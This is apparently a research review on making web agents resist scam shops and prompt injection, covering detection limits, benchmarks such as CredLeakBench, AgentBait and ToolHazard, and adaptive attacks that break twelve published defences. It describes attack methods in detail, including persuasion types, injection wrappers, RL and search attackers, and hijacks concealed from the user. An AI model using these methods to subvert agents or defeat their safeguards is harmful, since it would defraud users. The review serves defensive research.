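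$$D^* = \frac{p_{\text{honest}}}{p_{\text{honest}} + p_{\text{scam}}}$$

Suppose that 2% of honest shops and 18% of fake ones show a countdown clock. If the discriminator can use only this feature, a page with a clock has a 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18) = 10% chance of being honest. A generator that learns from its failures will drop the clock, and then any other feature that distinguishes its pages from honest ones. Once its pages appear exactly as often as the honest ones, D* is ½ for every page, and further training can't make the discriminator better than chance. A real discriminator will usually do worse than the formula because, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out, nobody knows the two frequencies in practice, so the discriminator has to estimate them from a limited set of examples.

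The generator in a generative adversarial network is rewarded for resembling real data, whereas a scam generator is rewarded when the agent pays. This difference hardly matters for a fake store, which can copy an honest page word for word because the harm comes after the payment, when the seller keeps the money and delivers nothing. Other scams have to put some evidence on the page. For example, a site that demands a fee before it releases a prize has to mention the fee. The results from ScamWorld fit this distinction but don't prove it. Shops that never deliver deceived agents in 31% of attempts, and phishing for login details did so in 7%.

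The value of ½ also depends on the training mix. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the usual training objective, which weights real and generated examples equally. Real shoppers meet far more honest stores than fake ones. If a share π of all shops is fake, the probability that a shop with a given page is fake is

$$\frac{\pi\, p_{\text{scam}}}{\pi\, p_{\text{scam}} + (1 - \pi)\, p_{\text{honest}}}$$

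For perfect copies, the two frequencies are equal and the expression reduces to π, so the agent knows no more after reading the page than before.

When fake shops are perfect copies of honest ones, the agent learns how common fakes are in its training data, but nothing about how to recognise one. With equal numbers of each, q is ½. Under the rewards above, buying then earns −4.5 on average and leaving earns 0, so the agent learns to abandon every shop. That policy is wrong on a web where one shop in 100 is fake, since buying there would earn 0.89 on average and leaving −0.98. A developer could train the agent at that realistic rate instead, but then it would learn to buy from every shop.

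### A worked example with one fake store in 100

Suppose an agent visits 10,000 stores, of which 100 are fake. It correctly flags 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the honest stores. These invented figures would be good results for a detector. But because there are so many more honest stores than fake ones, the agent raises 198 false alarms and only 95 correct ones.

| Situation | Fakes flagged (of 100) | Honest stores flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
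|---|---|---|---|
| The fakes differ from honest stores | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| The fakes are perfect copies | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Perfect copies, with an outside check | 20 | about 10 | 67% |

In the second row, the agent still flags 2% of honest stores, so it must also flag 2% of the copies. Making it more suspicious wouldn't help. If it flagged half of all stores, it would catch 50 fakes and reject 4,950 honest stores, and still only 1% of its flags would be right.

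The third row is for an agent that ignores the page and relies on a check the store's owner can't influence, such as a list of reported scam sites. The check catches 20% of fakes and wrongly flags one honest store in 1,000. Most of its warnings are right, but 80 of the 100 fakes get through.

The false-alarm rate in that row is an assumption, but the 20% is realistic. *ReDence* (2026), which describes a system for detecting scam sites, compared four browser protections on the malicious sites the system found. At first, the protections covered from 15.2% (Microsoft SmartScreen) to 20.1% (Norton Safe Web) of those sites. Hosting providers had removed 34.8% of the sites that phished for login details but only 12.6% of the other scams, so fake stores may stay online longer than fake bank sites.

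### Evidence that the attacker can't forge

The owner of a fake store controls everything on it, including the reviews, the security seals and the page about the company's history, but normally can't use the real brand's web address or change what other sites have published about the shop. The agent should therefore judge the page together with its address. A scammer can copy the brand's page, but a page at the brand's official address almost never comes from a scammer, so p_scam is close to zero for that combination of page and address, and D* is close to 1.

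CredLeakBench has the best measurement of how much such evidence helps. In one condition, Ahmed and colleagues gave agents each service's official domain and told them to compare it with the page's address. When the user had asked the agent to log in, the rate at which GPT-5-mini leaked information to impostors fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate for legitimate logins rose by 23.4 percentage points. Five of the seven models improved on both measures.

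When the user's request used cautious wording, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell by 50.5 points, about the same improvement, but its completion rate for legitimate logins also fell by 46.9 points. Most of the other models also completed fewer legitimate logins. This is roughly consistent with the limit argument, since caution makes the agent act less often on every site, whereas the official address gives it a way to tell the sites apart.

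However, the models didn't use all the evidence. CredLeakBench also counts a page as unsafe if it has the right address but lacks an encrypted connection. When users asked it to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked information in 90.6% of those cases, compared with 9.4% when the address contained a misspelling. Agents had apparently learned to compare names but not to check whether the connection was encrypted.

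An official address also helps only when the scammer imitates a business that has one. For a new shop that sells headphones under its own name, the agent would need other evidence, such as complaints from past customers or the age of the domain. Current agents may not look for this evidence unprompted. When ScamWorld explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts. Training could reward agents for consulting other sites, but only if the simulated web contains those sites and the attacker can't alter them.

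### DUDE: a trained evaluator for deceptive clicks

Most deceptive pages are not perfect copies, and an agent can learn something from their flaws. *Don't Click That*, published in May 2026, describes DUDE, a system that applies this idea to misleading interfaces. DUDE leaves the web agent unchanged and trains a separate evaluator model to check each click before it happens. The evaluator receives a screenshot, the user's task and the position of the proposed click. It classifies the click as legitimate, deceptive or useless, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Only clicks classified as legitimate go ahead, and otherwise the agent has to try something else.

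The evaluator's reward for a correct classification is its stated confidence. If the classification is wrong, the penalty is that confidence multiplied by a severity weight, which is 10 for approving a deceptive click, 1 for blocking a legitimate one, and between 1 and 2 for mistakes about useless clicks. A further factor adjusts the penalty for clicks that are hard to judge.

Without the uneven weights, the rate at which the evaluator approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%. Its overall pass rate fell only from 55.9% to 51.4%, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have missed most of the damage.

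In a second stage, another model reads the evaluator's mistakes and condenses them into written advice that is added to the evaluator's prompt. Neither stage worked well alone on one agent, Qwen3-VL-4B. The agent fell for a deceptive element on 2.0% of tasks without either stage, 5.5% with only the first, 4.5% with only the second, and none with both. The test had 200 tasks, so these rates represent 0 to 11 failures.

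The team built a benchmark of 1,407 scenarios, of which 910 are ordinary web pages and 497 are deceptive. The team collected 200 of the deceptive scenarios by hand from real sites, and the other 297 came from an automated process. The deceptive scenarios cover pressure tactics, misleading presentation, emotional appeals and overlays that pretend to be the next step of the task. The paper's headline result is that DUDE reduced susceptibility to deception by 53.8%. Its results tables don't show where that number comes from, and the reductions they give for individual agents vary more than the single figure suggests. The table below shows the results with the larger of two evaluators.

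| Agent | Deceived without DUDE | Deceived with DUDE | Completed without DUDE | Completed with DUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 63.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 1.5% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 60.5% |

Qwen and GLM were rarely deceived even without DUDE, because they rarely clicked anything useful. GLM failed about 86.5% of its tasks by clicking on irrelevant parts of the page, so much of DUDE's benefit for these two agents was ordinary help with clicking. The result for UI-TARS is more informative, as its deceived attempts fell from 47 to three. With the smaller evaluator, it was never deceived but completed only 35.5% of tasks, fewer than with no evaluator. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the stated limit is three steps per task but the reported averages go up to 29.

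DUDE's evaluator practised on its past mistakes, but no attacker revised the deceptive pages in response. The pages also differ from a fake store in a more basic way, because every deceptive screenshot contains a correct element to click as well as a misleading one. On a fake store, the payment button does exactly what the user asked for, and a screenshot of the store may look the same as one from an honest shop.

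### AgentBait: false claims and a consistency check

AgentBait, from *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, January 2026), comes closer to fraud. This team, which is separate from ScamWorld's, studied social engineering, in which an attacker persuades a target to do something unsafe. Their pages make false or manipulative claims rather than ordering the agent to abandon its task. For example, a survey might offer a prize draw and then ask for a bank card number.

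Each attack combines one of five kinds of persuasion with one of four harmful acts. The persuasion can be a trusted name, urgency, popularity, a reward, or an extra step that seems to belong to the task. The harmful act can be granting a permission, downloading a file, disclosing personal details, or disclosing highly sensitive details. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the attacks, and the team inserted them into template pages for shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email. The team ran the resulting 500 tasks on five open-source agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time.

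The team also varied how well each attack fitted what the agent already knew. The table shows the average success rates.

| How the harmful act relates to the user's request | The page contradicts known facts | Nothing known contradicts the page |
|---|---|---|
| It conflicts with the request | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| It seems to fit but goes too far | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| It fits the request fully | 81.0% | Not counted as AgentBait |

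The attacks succeeded more often when the harmful act was closer to the user's request. One would expect this weakness in agents that judge a page mainly by whether it helps them finish the task. In a smaller experiment on course registration, an added step presented as completing the user's own registration succeeded in 78.4% of attempts, compared with 48.4% for one that mentioned a different course.

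A plain fake store belongs in the empty cell. The user wants to buy headphones, the store offers to sell them, and the agent knows nothing that would contradict the offer. Wu, Hong and colleagues exclude this case because they attribute any risk in it to the task itself, not to manipulation. Their definition is consistent, but it leaves out the kind of scam that is hardest to detect.

Their defence, Supervisor, has the same gap. It runs alongside the agent and involves no training. Before a risky action, it uses a language model to check whether the page contradicts the facts supplied with the task, and whether the action goes beyond what the request permits. Supervisor reduced the attack success rate by 78.1% on average, compared with 63.9% for the next best defence. On 500 ordinary tasks, average completion fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt did the least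 to stop the attacks. A one-sentence warning succeeded in ScamWorld, but ScamWorld tested newer models on different attacks.

In one of Supervisor's successes, an agent was applying for a job when a pop-up asked for an identity number. Supervisor blocked the request because the task description said the official process required no sensitive information. A user buying from an unfamiliar shop usually couldn't supply such a decisive fact in advance. Supervisor can also consult outside services that rate the safety of links, but the team switched this off because the test pages ran on the team's own machines. So the experiment didn't test the part of the defence that might work against a perfect copy of a real site.

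Gemini wrote the attacks in a batch, and they did not adapt to the agent or defence they were tested against. The team describes resistance to adaptive attackers as an open question.

### No published system trains an agent on generated scams

As of November 2026, no published system appears to generate scam pages inside a web agent's training loop. The table shows which parts of the method exist separately.

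| System | How the page misleads the agent | Honest comparison | Do the pages adapt? | What learns to resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim2Real | Injected instructions | The same task without the injection | Yes | The agent |
| DUDE | Misleading buttons, overlays and pressure | Other, ordinary web pages | No | A separate evaluator |
| AgentBait | False claims and plausible extra steps | Separate ordinary tasks | No | Nothing |
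| CredLeakBench | Impostor login pages | The same service at its official address | No | Nothing |
| CAVEAT | Ranking, promotion and late fees, with no false facts | The same marketplace without steering | No | The agent |

Of the co-training systems, DMAST is the closest to training agents against scam pages, but its agent never has to decide whether a shop exists. DECEPTICON adapted pages to an agent for one round, but only to build a test.

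Other researchers have developed scams that change, but have not trained a web agent on them. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) uses a language model to write phishing attacks and a genetic algorithm to repeatedly keep and vary the most successful ones. The targets are simulated people, some of whom learn from experience, and the attacks evolved to get around what the targets already knew about phishing. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) has eight models play scammer and target against one another in conversation rather than on web pages.

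Work on deceptive shopping pages has mostly kept the deception fixed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) inserts misleading elements into a shop while the agent uses it, but the researchers choose each element in advance. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) tests a defence on TrickyArena's 88 pairings of a task with one trick, and on 68 more with two to four tricks active at once.

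CAVEAT is the only one of these projects that trained a shopping agent against a misleading marketplace with a known right answer. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a separate simulated environment. They then let Qwen shop for laptops and taught it the action Sol would have taken at each point it reached. On 16 tasks with other products, each attempted three times, the number of best purchases rose from two (4.2%) to 11 (22.9%). The marketplace never misstated a fact and the right answer was always somewhere on the site, so the agent had to learn to search further and check the full price.

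Both figures include a tool that helps the agent record the user's requirements and check its choice before paying. Without any training, that tool raised the rate for a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, from 11.7% to 66.7% on the full set of 20 tasks.

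## Does the agent learn to spot scams or the generator's style?

An agent trained on generated scam pages may learn to refuse nearly all of them, either because it checks who the seller is or because it recognizes the generator's writing style. Recognizing the style earns the same reward but gives no protection from a scammer who uses a different model.

### How the shortcut arises

The simplest training set would combine honest pages from real shops with scam pages written by a single model. A model tends to reuse phrases, arrange its pages in similar ways and leave similar gaps in the code. These patterns have nothing to do with fraud, but in this training set they would identify every scam. Each real sign of fraud appears on only some scam pages, since one fake shop has a misspelled address and another asks for an odd fee. If the agent is rewarded only for its final decision and can earn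 full reward from the patterns alone, it gains nothing by also checking the address.

Adding a few honest pages by the same generator would help only a little. Suppose training uses equal numbers of scam and honest pages, and the generator writes all the scams and 10% of the honest pages. For every 100 scams in its style there are 10 honest pages, so a page in that style has a 10/110, or about 9%, chance of being honest. The agent therefore still has a strong reason to leave any page in that style. The style stops being a clue only when the generator writes the same share of the honest pages as of the scams, which raises the chance to 50%.

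Reinforcement learning can also give the generator habits that a fresh copy of the same model lacks, so honest pages written by the fresh copy could still differ in style from the scam pages. The developer can reduce this risk by having the current version of the generator write both kinds of page.

AdvSim2Real avoids part of this problem for prompt injection. The same frozen model, WebWorld, writes both the clean and the attacked pages. Hashmi and colleagues report that it renders a planted notice in the style of the surrounding page. The agent therefore can't detect an attack from the general look of a page, though it might still detect one from the wording of the notice.

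### Whether a shared base model makes it easier

In AdvSim2Real and CoER, the attacker and the agent start as copies of the same model. This could make the shortcut easier to learn, because language models can sometimes recognise their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), models had to pick which of two summaries of a news article they had written. When the other summary came from a person or one of two other models, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were both right more than 90% of the time. What they learned on one collection of articles also carried over to another.

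The fine-tuning result is more relevant because adversarial training also gives a model many chances to learn the difference. All three models were also best at telling their own summaries apart from those written by people. A training set of generated scams and real honest shops would give the agent the same easy comparison.

These results may not apply to web agents. The models usually saw two texts side by side, whereas an agent sees one page at a time. With a single summary and no fine-tuning, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test with short fables in which GPT-4 was right less than half the time. They also trained their models explicitly to identify the author, while an agent would have to discover the clue from its rewards. A shared base model may therefore help an agent learn the shortcut, but an agent could also learn the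 habits of an unrelated model.

The same experiments found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and that this bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. If the bias extends to shops, it could have the opposite effect at the start of training, making the agent too trusting of scam pages written by its own base model. Part of the improvement during training would then come from removing that bias, which would help little against scams written by other models or people.

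### Two precedents from image classification

An image classifier can do well against the attack it was trained on without becoming much harder to fool. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained against a single-step attack, which calculates once how to shift the pixels and then shifts them all. Such a network can lower its error by becoming hard to fool, or by changing so that the attack's one calculation gives a poor shift. Its score against the training attack doesn't show which of these happened.

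The evidence pointed to the attack's poor calculation as the explanation. Tramèr and colleagues used a stronger attack to estimate the worst case, then measured how close the single-step attack came to it. The single-step attack reached 19% of the worst case against an ordinary Inception v3 network, which classifies photographs, but 7% against one trained against the attack. A different network, Inception v4, mislabelled 31.1% of the altered images made with the trained network, compared with 39.2% of those made with the ordinary one. When the team added a small random shift before the calculation, the trained network's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

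Their remedy was to mix in altered images made with other networks, which stayed fixed during training, so the network being trained couldn't weaken those attacks. The table shows the share of images that each version mislabelled. The last column gives that share for the most successful of 20 attacks made with networks not used in training.

| Training of Inception v3 | No attack | Training attack | Strongest outside attack |
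|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Attacks made with the network itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| The same, plus attacks from two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| The same, plus attacks from three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

A developer who looked only at the training attack would have picked the second row, although both mixtures were more robust to outside attacks. Adding a third fixed network barely changed the last column, so Tramèr and colleagues credit most of the gain to separating the attack from the network being trained, and little of it to greater variety.

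The parallel with web agents is loose, because an agent that recognises a generator's style doesn't make the generator's scams less convincing to others. But an agent in co-training does influence its attacker, which learns from the agent's failures. The agent couldn't influence scams from models outside that loop. Using a stronger attacker may not be enough. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* covers only training on single-step attacks, but *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that networks trained on multi-step attacks have the same problem.

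Robust overfitting is a different failure, in which further adversarial training makes a network less robust on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks for longer than necessary and kept testing them under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error under attack fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on the training images kept falling. On the larger ImageNet collection, the error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

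Training and testing used the same kind of attack, so these networks had overfitted to the training images, not to the attacker. Keeping the best version of each network from partway through training matched the results of newer, more elaborate training methods. Most of the other remedies Rice and colleagues tried did no better.

An agent that trains repeatedly on the same generated shops could have the same problem. Fresh pages in every round would probably reduce it, but they wouldn't stop the agent from learning a style that all the pages share. To stop training at the right time, a developer therefore needs test pages from a different generator, because the agent could keep improving on new pages from the training generator as it learns their style.

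### A test that separates the two explanations

Three sets of test pages would show what the agent has learned.

| Test pages | An agent that learned the style | An agent that learned to spot scams |
|---|---|---|
| Honest shops written by the training generator | Leaves without buying | Buys |
| The training scams, rewritten by another generator | Pays | Leaves |
| Archived pages from real scams | Usually pays | Leaves if there is evidence of fraud |

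The rewritten scams must change only the wording and layout, keeping the same seller, address, prices and false claims. Otherwise the agent might fail because the new scam is harder to spot. The second generator should come from a different model family, since related models may share stylistic patterns. Each scam also needs some detectable sign of fraud, because no agent can be expected to recognize a perfect copy of an honest shop as a scam. Each set of scams should include honest pages from the same source to show whether the agent simply leaves every unfamiliar shop.

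Most real agents would probably fall between the two columns. With honest and scam pages from both generators, a developer can measure how much each clue contributes. Suppose an agent leaves this share of shops without buying (the figures are invented):

| Who wrote the page | Scam pages | Honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Training generator | 95% | 35% |
| Another generator | 60% | 5% |

Fraud raises the agent's chance of leaving a page by 60 percentage points when the training generator wrote the page and by 55 when the other generator did, an average of 57.5. The training generator's style raises it by 35 points on scam pages and 30 on honest ones, an average of 32.5. An agent that had learned only the style would show no effect of fraud, so this one has learned something about fraud, but less than the 95% that the developer would see during training suggests.

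Machine-written text is an unreliable sign of fraud, because honest shops as well as real scammers use language models to write their pages. An agent that relied on this sign would turn away from many ordinary businesses, and a scammer could escape detection by switching to another model.

### Which studies have run parts of this test

The full test requires an agent trained on generated scams, and no published system appears to include one. ScamWorld comes closest to supplying the archived pages, but many of its copies lacked a checkout or images. Wu and colleagues filled those gaps with a coding assistant and an image generator, so both the scam sites and the honest ones contain traces of a model's style.

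Studies of prompt injection have run something like the rewritten-scam test, using an unfamiliar attacker. The agents in AdvSim2Real and CoER did better against such an attacker after training, and GPT-5.6 resisted replayed attacks written by people, so these agents had learned more than their attacker's style. However, an unfamiliar attacker usually uses different tricks as well as different wording, so when an agent does worse against it, the result doesn't show which difference was responsible.

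Hashmi and colleagues compare pages that carry a hostile notice with pages that have no injection. An agent could do well on both by ignoring every notice, including those the user would want it to read. The comparison could also include harmless notices written by the attacker model, such as a genuine warning that a delivery address is incomplete, as a counterpart to the generator's honest pages.

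### Rewards for new attacks

More varied attacks might also make the agent less reliant on the generator's style, because a generator that keeps changing has fewer fixed patterns to recognise. GPT-Red produced more varied attacks because it faced many defenders. Other researchers have sought more variety by changing the attacker's reward.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, gave an attacker extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. The main parts of its reward were

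$$R(y) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{wording}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

Here x is the attacker's prompt, y is the chatbot's reply and R measures how toxic the reply is. B_wording falls as the prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts. B_meaning falls as the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, becomes more similar to those of earlier prompts. The two λ values set how much novelty counts. Two other terms reward unpredictable output and discourage gibberish.

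When continuing film reviews, the attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained without the novelty rewards, but its prompts were more varied. On instruction-following tasks, its prompts were more varied and also drew more toxic replies. Rewarding the attacker for variety in the chatbot's replies worked less well, because the attacker can get different replies by reusing a prompt. Hong and colleagues judged their method by the toxicity of the replies and the variety of the prompts, which don't show whether a defender trained on those prompts would resist a new attacker.

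*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that attackers trained with novelty rewards still narrowed to a few attacks or stopped finding effective ones. It instead uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each attack in proportion to its reward. If there were only two attacks, with rewards of 3 and 1, an attacker that maximises reward would always use the first, while a GFlowNet would use the first 75% of the time and the second 25%.

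Chatbots trained on the resulting prompts also resisted other attackers trained with reinforcement learning. This is more direct evidence than a diversity score, because those attackers had not written the training data. However, it comes from harmful requests in a chat, where the attacker doesn't have to invent a shop.

GFlowNets have difficulties of their own. To make the probability of attack x proportional to its reward, the model needs P(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward of all possible attacks. Nobody can add up that total, so the model has to estimate it. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe such training as unstable and prone to mode collapse, particularly when the rewards are noisy. Their version compares attacks in pairs, which removes Z from the calculation:

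$$\frac{P(x_1)}{P(x_2)} = \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}$$

They report more stable training and attacks that are both more effective and more varied.

RETA's strategy dictionary is more abstract than any of these measures because it compares attacks by how they justify their requests rather than by their wording.

### ToolHazard: new settings for the same attacks

Another approach is to vary the environment around the attack. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write small working programs that simulate services such as a hospital's billing system or an online shop's stock records. One model tests each program's functions and another checks the results. The system then looks for text fields that an outsider could edit and the agent would later read, such as reviews or patient notes, and plants an instruction in them. Writing and checking a new environment costs about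 $0.59, and adding an attack costs about $0.05.

The agents use these services through function calls, and Mou and colleagues explicitly exclude web pages. The agent's reward is its score on the user's task minus its score on the injected task, so doing nothing earns no reward.

The settings vary widely, but every planted instruction comes in one of six fixed wrappers, the surrounding text that makes it seem legitimate. Mou and colleagues tested whether training on three wrappers helps against the other three.

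| Training of Qwen3-8B | User's tasks completed under attack | Success of attacks in the three test wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.57% | 37.19% |
| Training without attacks | 71.98% | 28.75% |
| Training with the three other wrappers | 73.31% | 26.92% |
| Training with all six wrappers | 74.59% | 25.45% |

Of the 10.27-point drop from 37.19% to 26.92%, 8.44 points also appeared in the agent that had never trained on an attack. Training on the three other wrappers accounted for the remaining 1.83 points, or about five of the 261 test cases. Mou and colleagues take the drop as evidence that robustness transfers to unseen attacks, but most of the improvement seems to come from the agent getting better at ordinary tasks, as in AdvSim2Real.

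Training on attacks made a larger difference on AgentDojo, which other researchers built. Attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 27.08% of cases after training without attacks and 18.34% after training with them. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rates were 13.07% and 7.17%. However, AgentDojo already used one of the six wrappers, so the results are better evidence of transfer to new tasks than to new kinds of attack.

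### Different wording, same fraud

Variety of form can matter a great deal for prompt injection. On ToolHazard's test tasks, GPT-5 fell for an older wrapper 1.18% of the time and for a newer one, which presents the injected task as a ready-made function call, 59.14% of the time. The wrapper is much of the reason the agent obeys, so seeing more wrappers exposes the agent to more of the attack.

A fake store's wording matters less than the facts behind it. A generator could write 1,000 headphone shops with different names, layouts and sales pitches that all take payment and send nothing. A novelty reward based on text would score them as varied, but an agent trained on them might learn to check a shop's address and still pay a deposit to a landlord who doesn't own the flat. The same reward would not score a scam shop as novel if it perfectly copied an honest one, because the two contain the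 same words.

Measuring how much the deception varies requires labels for the fraud itself. For ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues catalogued 38 fraud mechanisms in 14 families. Two experts used the catalogue to label 3,416 pages, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then kept only one site from each template or campaign and included at least five sites for every mechanism.

A developer could use labels like these to calculate the effective number of frauds in a training set:

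$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where p_i is the share of pages that use mechanism i. If all 38 mechanisms are equally common, N is 38. If 900 of 1,000 pages use one mechanism and 100 use another, N is only about 1.4, however different the pages look. Rewarding the generator for rare mechanisms would raise N, although a catalogue of known frauds can't give credit for inventing a new one.

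Varying the frauds would not remove the style shortcut, because one model could write all 38 in the same recognisable style. A developer would also need several generators, each writing equal numbers of honest and fraudulent pages. To test the agent on unfamiliar frauds, the developer could leave whole families of fraud mechanisms out of training, much as Mou and colleagues left out three wrappers. The comparison should include an agent trained only on ordinary shopping, because a similar baseline accounted for most of the apparent gain in ToolHazard.

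## Does the robustness last when attackers adapt to the finished agent?

After a developer releases an agent, its model stays the same until the next update, but attackers can keep revising their pages. The evidence on whether robustness lasts against such attackers comes from research on prompt injection and jailbreaks, not on scam pages.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, broke eight defences with adaptive attacks that succeeded more than half the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, later attacked a wider range of defences and put more effort into each attack. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

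They used four kinds of attack, all of which propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. The first calculates how changing each piece of the text would affect the model's answer, which requires access to the model's internals. The second is an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, with five tries per session. The third is a search in which one model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 attempts per case. The fourth is a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

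| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on prepared attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
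| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

The rates come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attackers also had favourable conditions. The reinforcement learning attacker, for example, had access to the description of each defence in the paper that introduced it. Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence and 95% with its details. The team wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, and didn't try to minimise the resources used.

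People succeeded more often than the search. On the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since it sets the combined results of many participants against a single run of the search. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

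Most individual submissions failed, however. On one task where GPT-5 Mini had the Spotlighting defence, fewer than 1% worked. The same competition can therefore produce a success rate of 100% if one counts tasks that anyone broke, or less than 1% if one counts single submissions.

### Which of the twelve resemble a co-trained agent

None of the 12 defenses is a co-trained web agent. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model itself, but on attacks prepared in advance, so they resemble the fixed training sets that He and colleagues compared with RETA. Nasr and colleagues see their failure as a repeat of what happened with image classifiers, where the only training that gave meaningful robustness searched for new attacks inside the training loop, and it protected only against the kinds of attack in that search. This is an argument for co-training over training on a fixed set.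 Wallace and colleagues cite the same weakness of fixed data as a reason for building GPT-Red.

Of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel is the closest to co-training. It prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring outside text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the system treats the text as an attack. Its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective, like the one Mądry and colleagues used for images, to make it sensitive to adaptive attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker still evaded the detector in every case, and made the protected model do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. This shows that a min-max objective does not guarantee robustness, but it is weak evidence about co-trained agents, because the tasks were simple, such as sorting messages into spam and normal, and the detector never had to complete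 a purchase or another long task.

The attacker on Data Sentinel scored poorly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved rapidly. It could build on those texts because its score rose as it got closer to success. CoER's finished agent kept a further-trained attacker below 1%, but Zhang and colleagues define that attacker's reward as 1 for a success and 0.05 for any correctly formatted failure. A near miss therefore earns the same reward as a hopeless attempt, which makes the attacker's low success rate weaker evidence of robustness.

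The search results also roughly measure what training on prepared attacks achieves. Meta-SecAlign is a further-trained version of Llama-3.3 70B, so the first two rows of this table compare the same model before and after that training. The rates are for AgentDojo tasks with no other defence.

| Model | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
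| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Training appears to have made the model seven times as resistant to the fixed attack. But an attacker who kept trying needed only about 2.6 times as many attempts as before training, and still nearly always succeeded. GPT-5 Mini seemed invulnerable to the fixed attack, but an attacker who kept trying succeeded in three-quarters of cases. Its median of 58 attempts understates how hard it was to attack, because the median excludes the cases where the attacker failed.

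### Thirteen models in a public competition

Another public competition compared models rather than defences added to them, and OpenAI reused its scenarios for GPT-Red. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 of their 271,588 attempts succeeded. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user.

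Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus in 13. Both models did worse in the scenarios with a graphical interface, which are the most similar to web browsing, with rates of 1.1% for Opus and 16.2% for Gemini. Across all the models, scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to robustness, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

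These rates could be too high or too low for a real product. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action to cause, and the organisers had asked for outside filters to be turned off. But each attack had only one chance to influence the agent, and a hijacking that the agent mentioned to the user usually didn't count.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If each model had only a few weaknesses that participants soon used up, growth would have slowed. But participants could reuse a working trick in other scenarios, so the steady growth doesn't mean they kept finding new ones.

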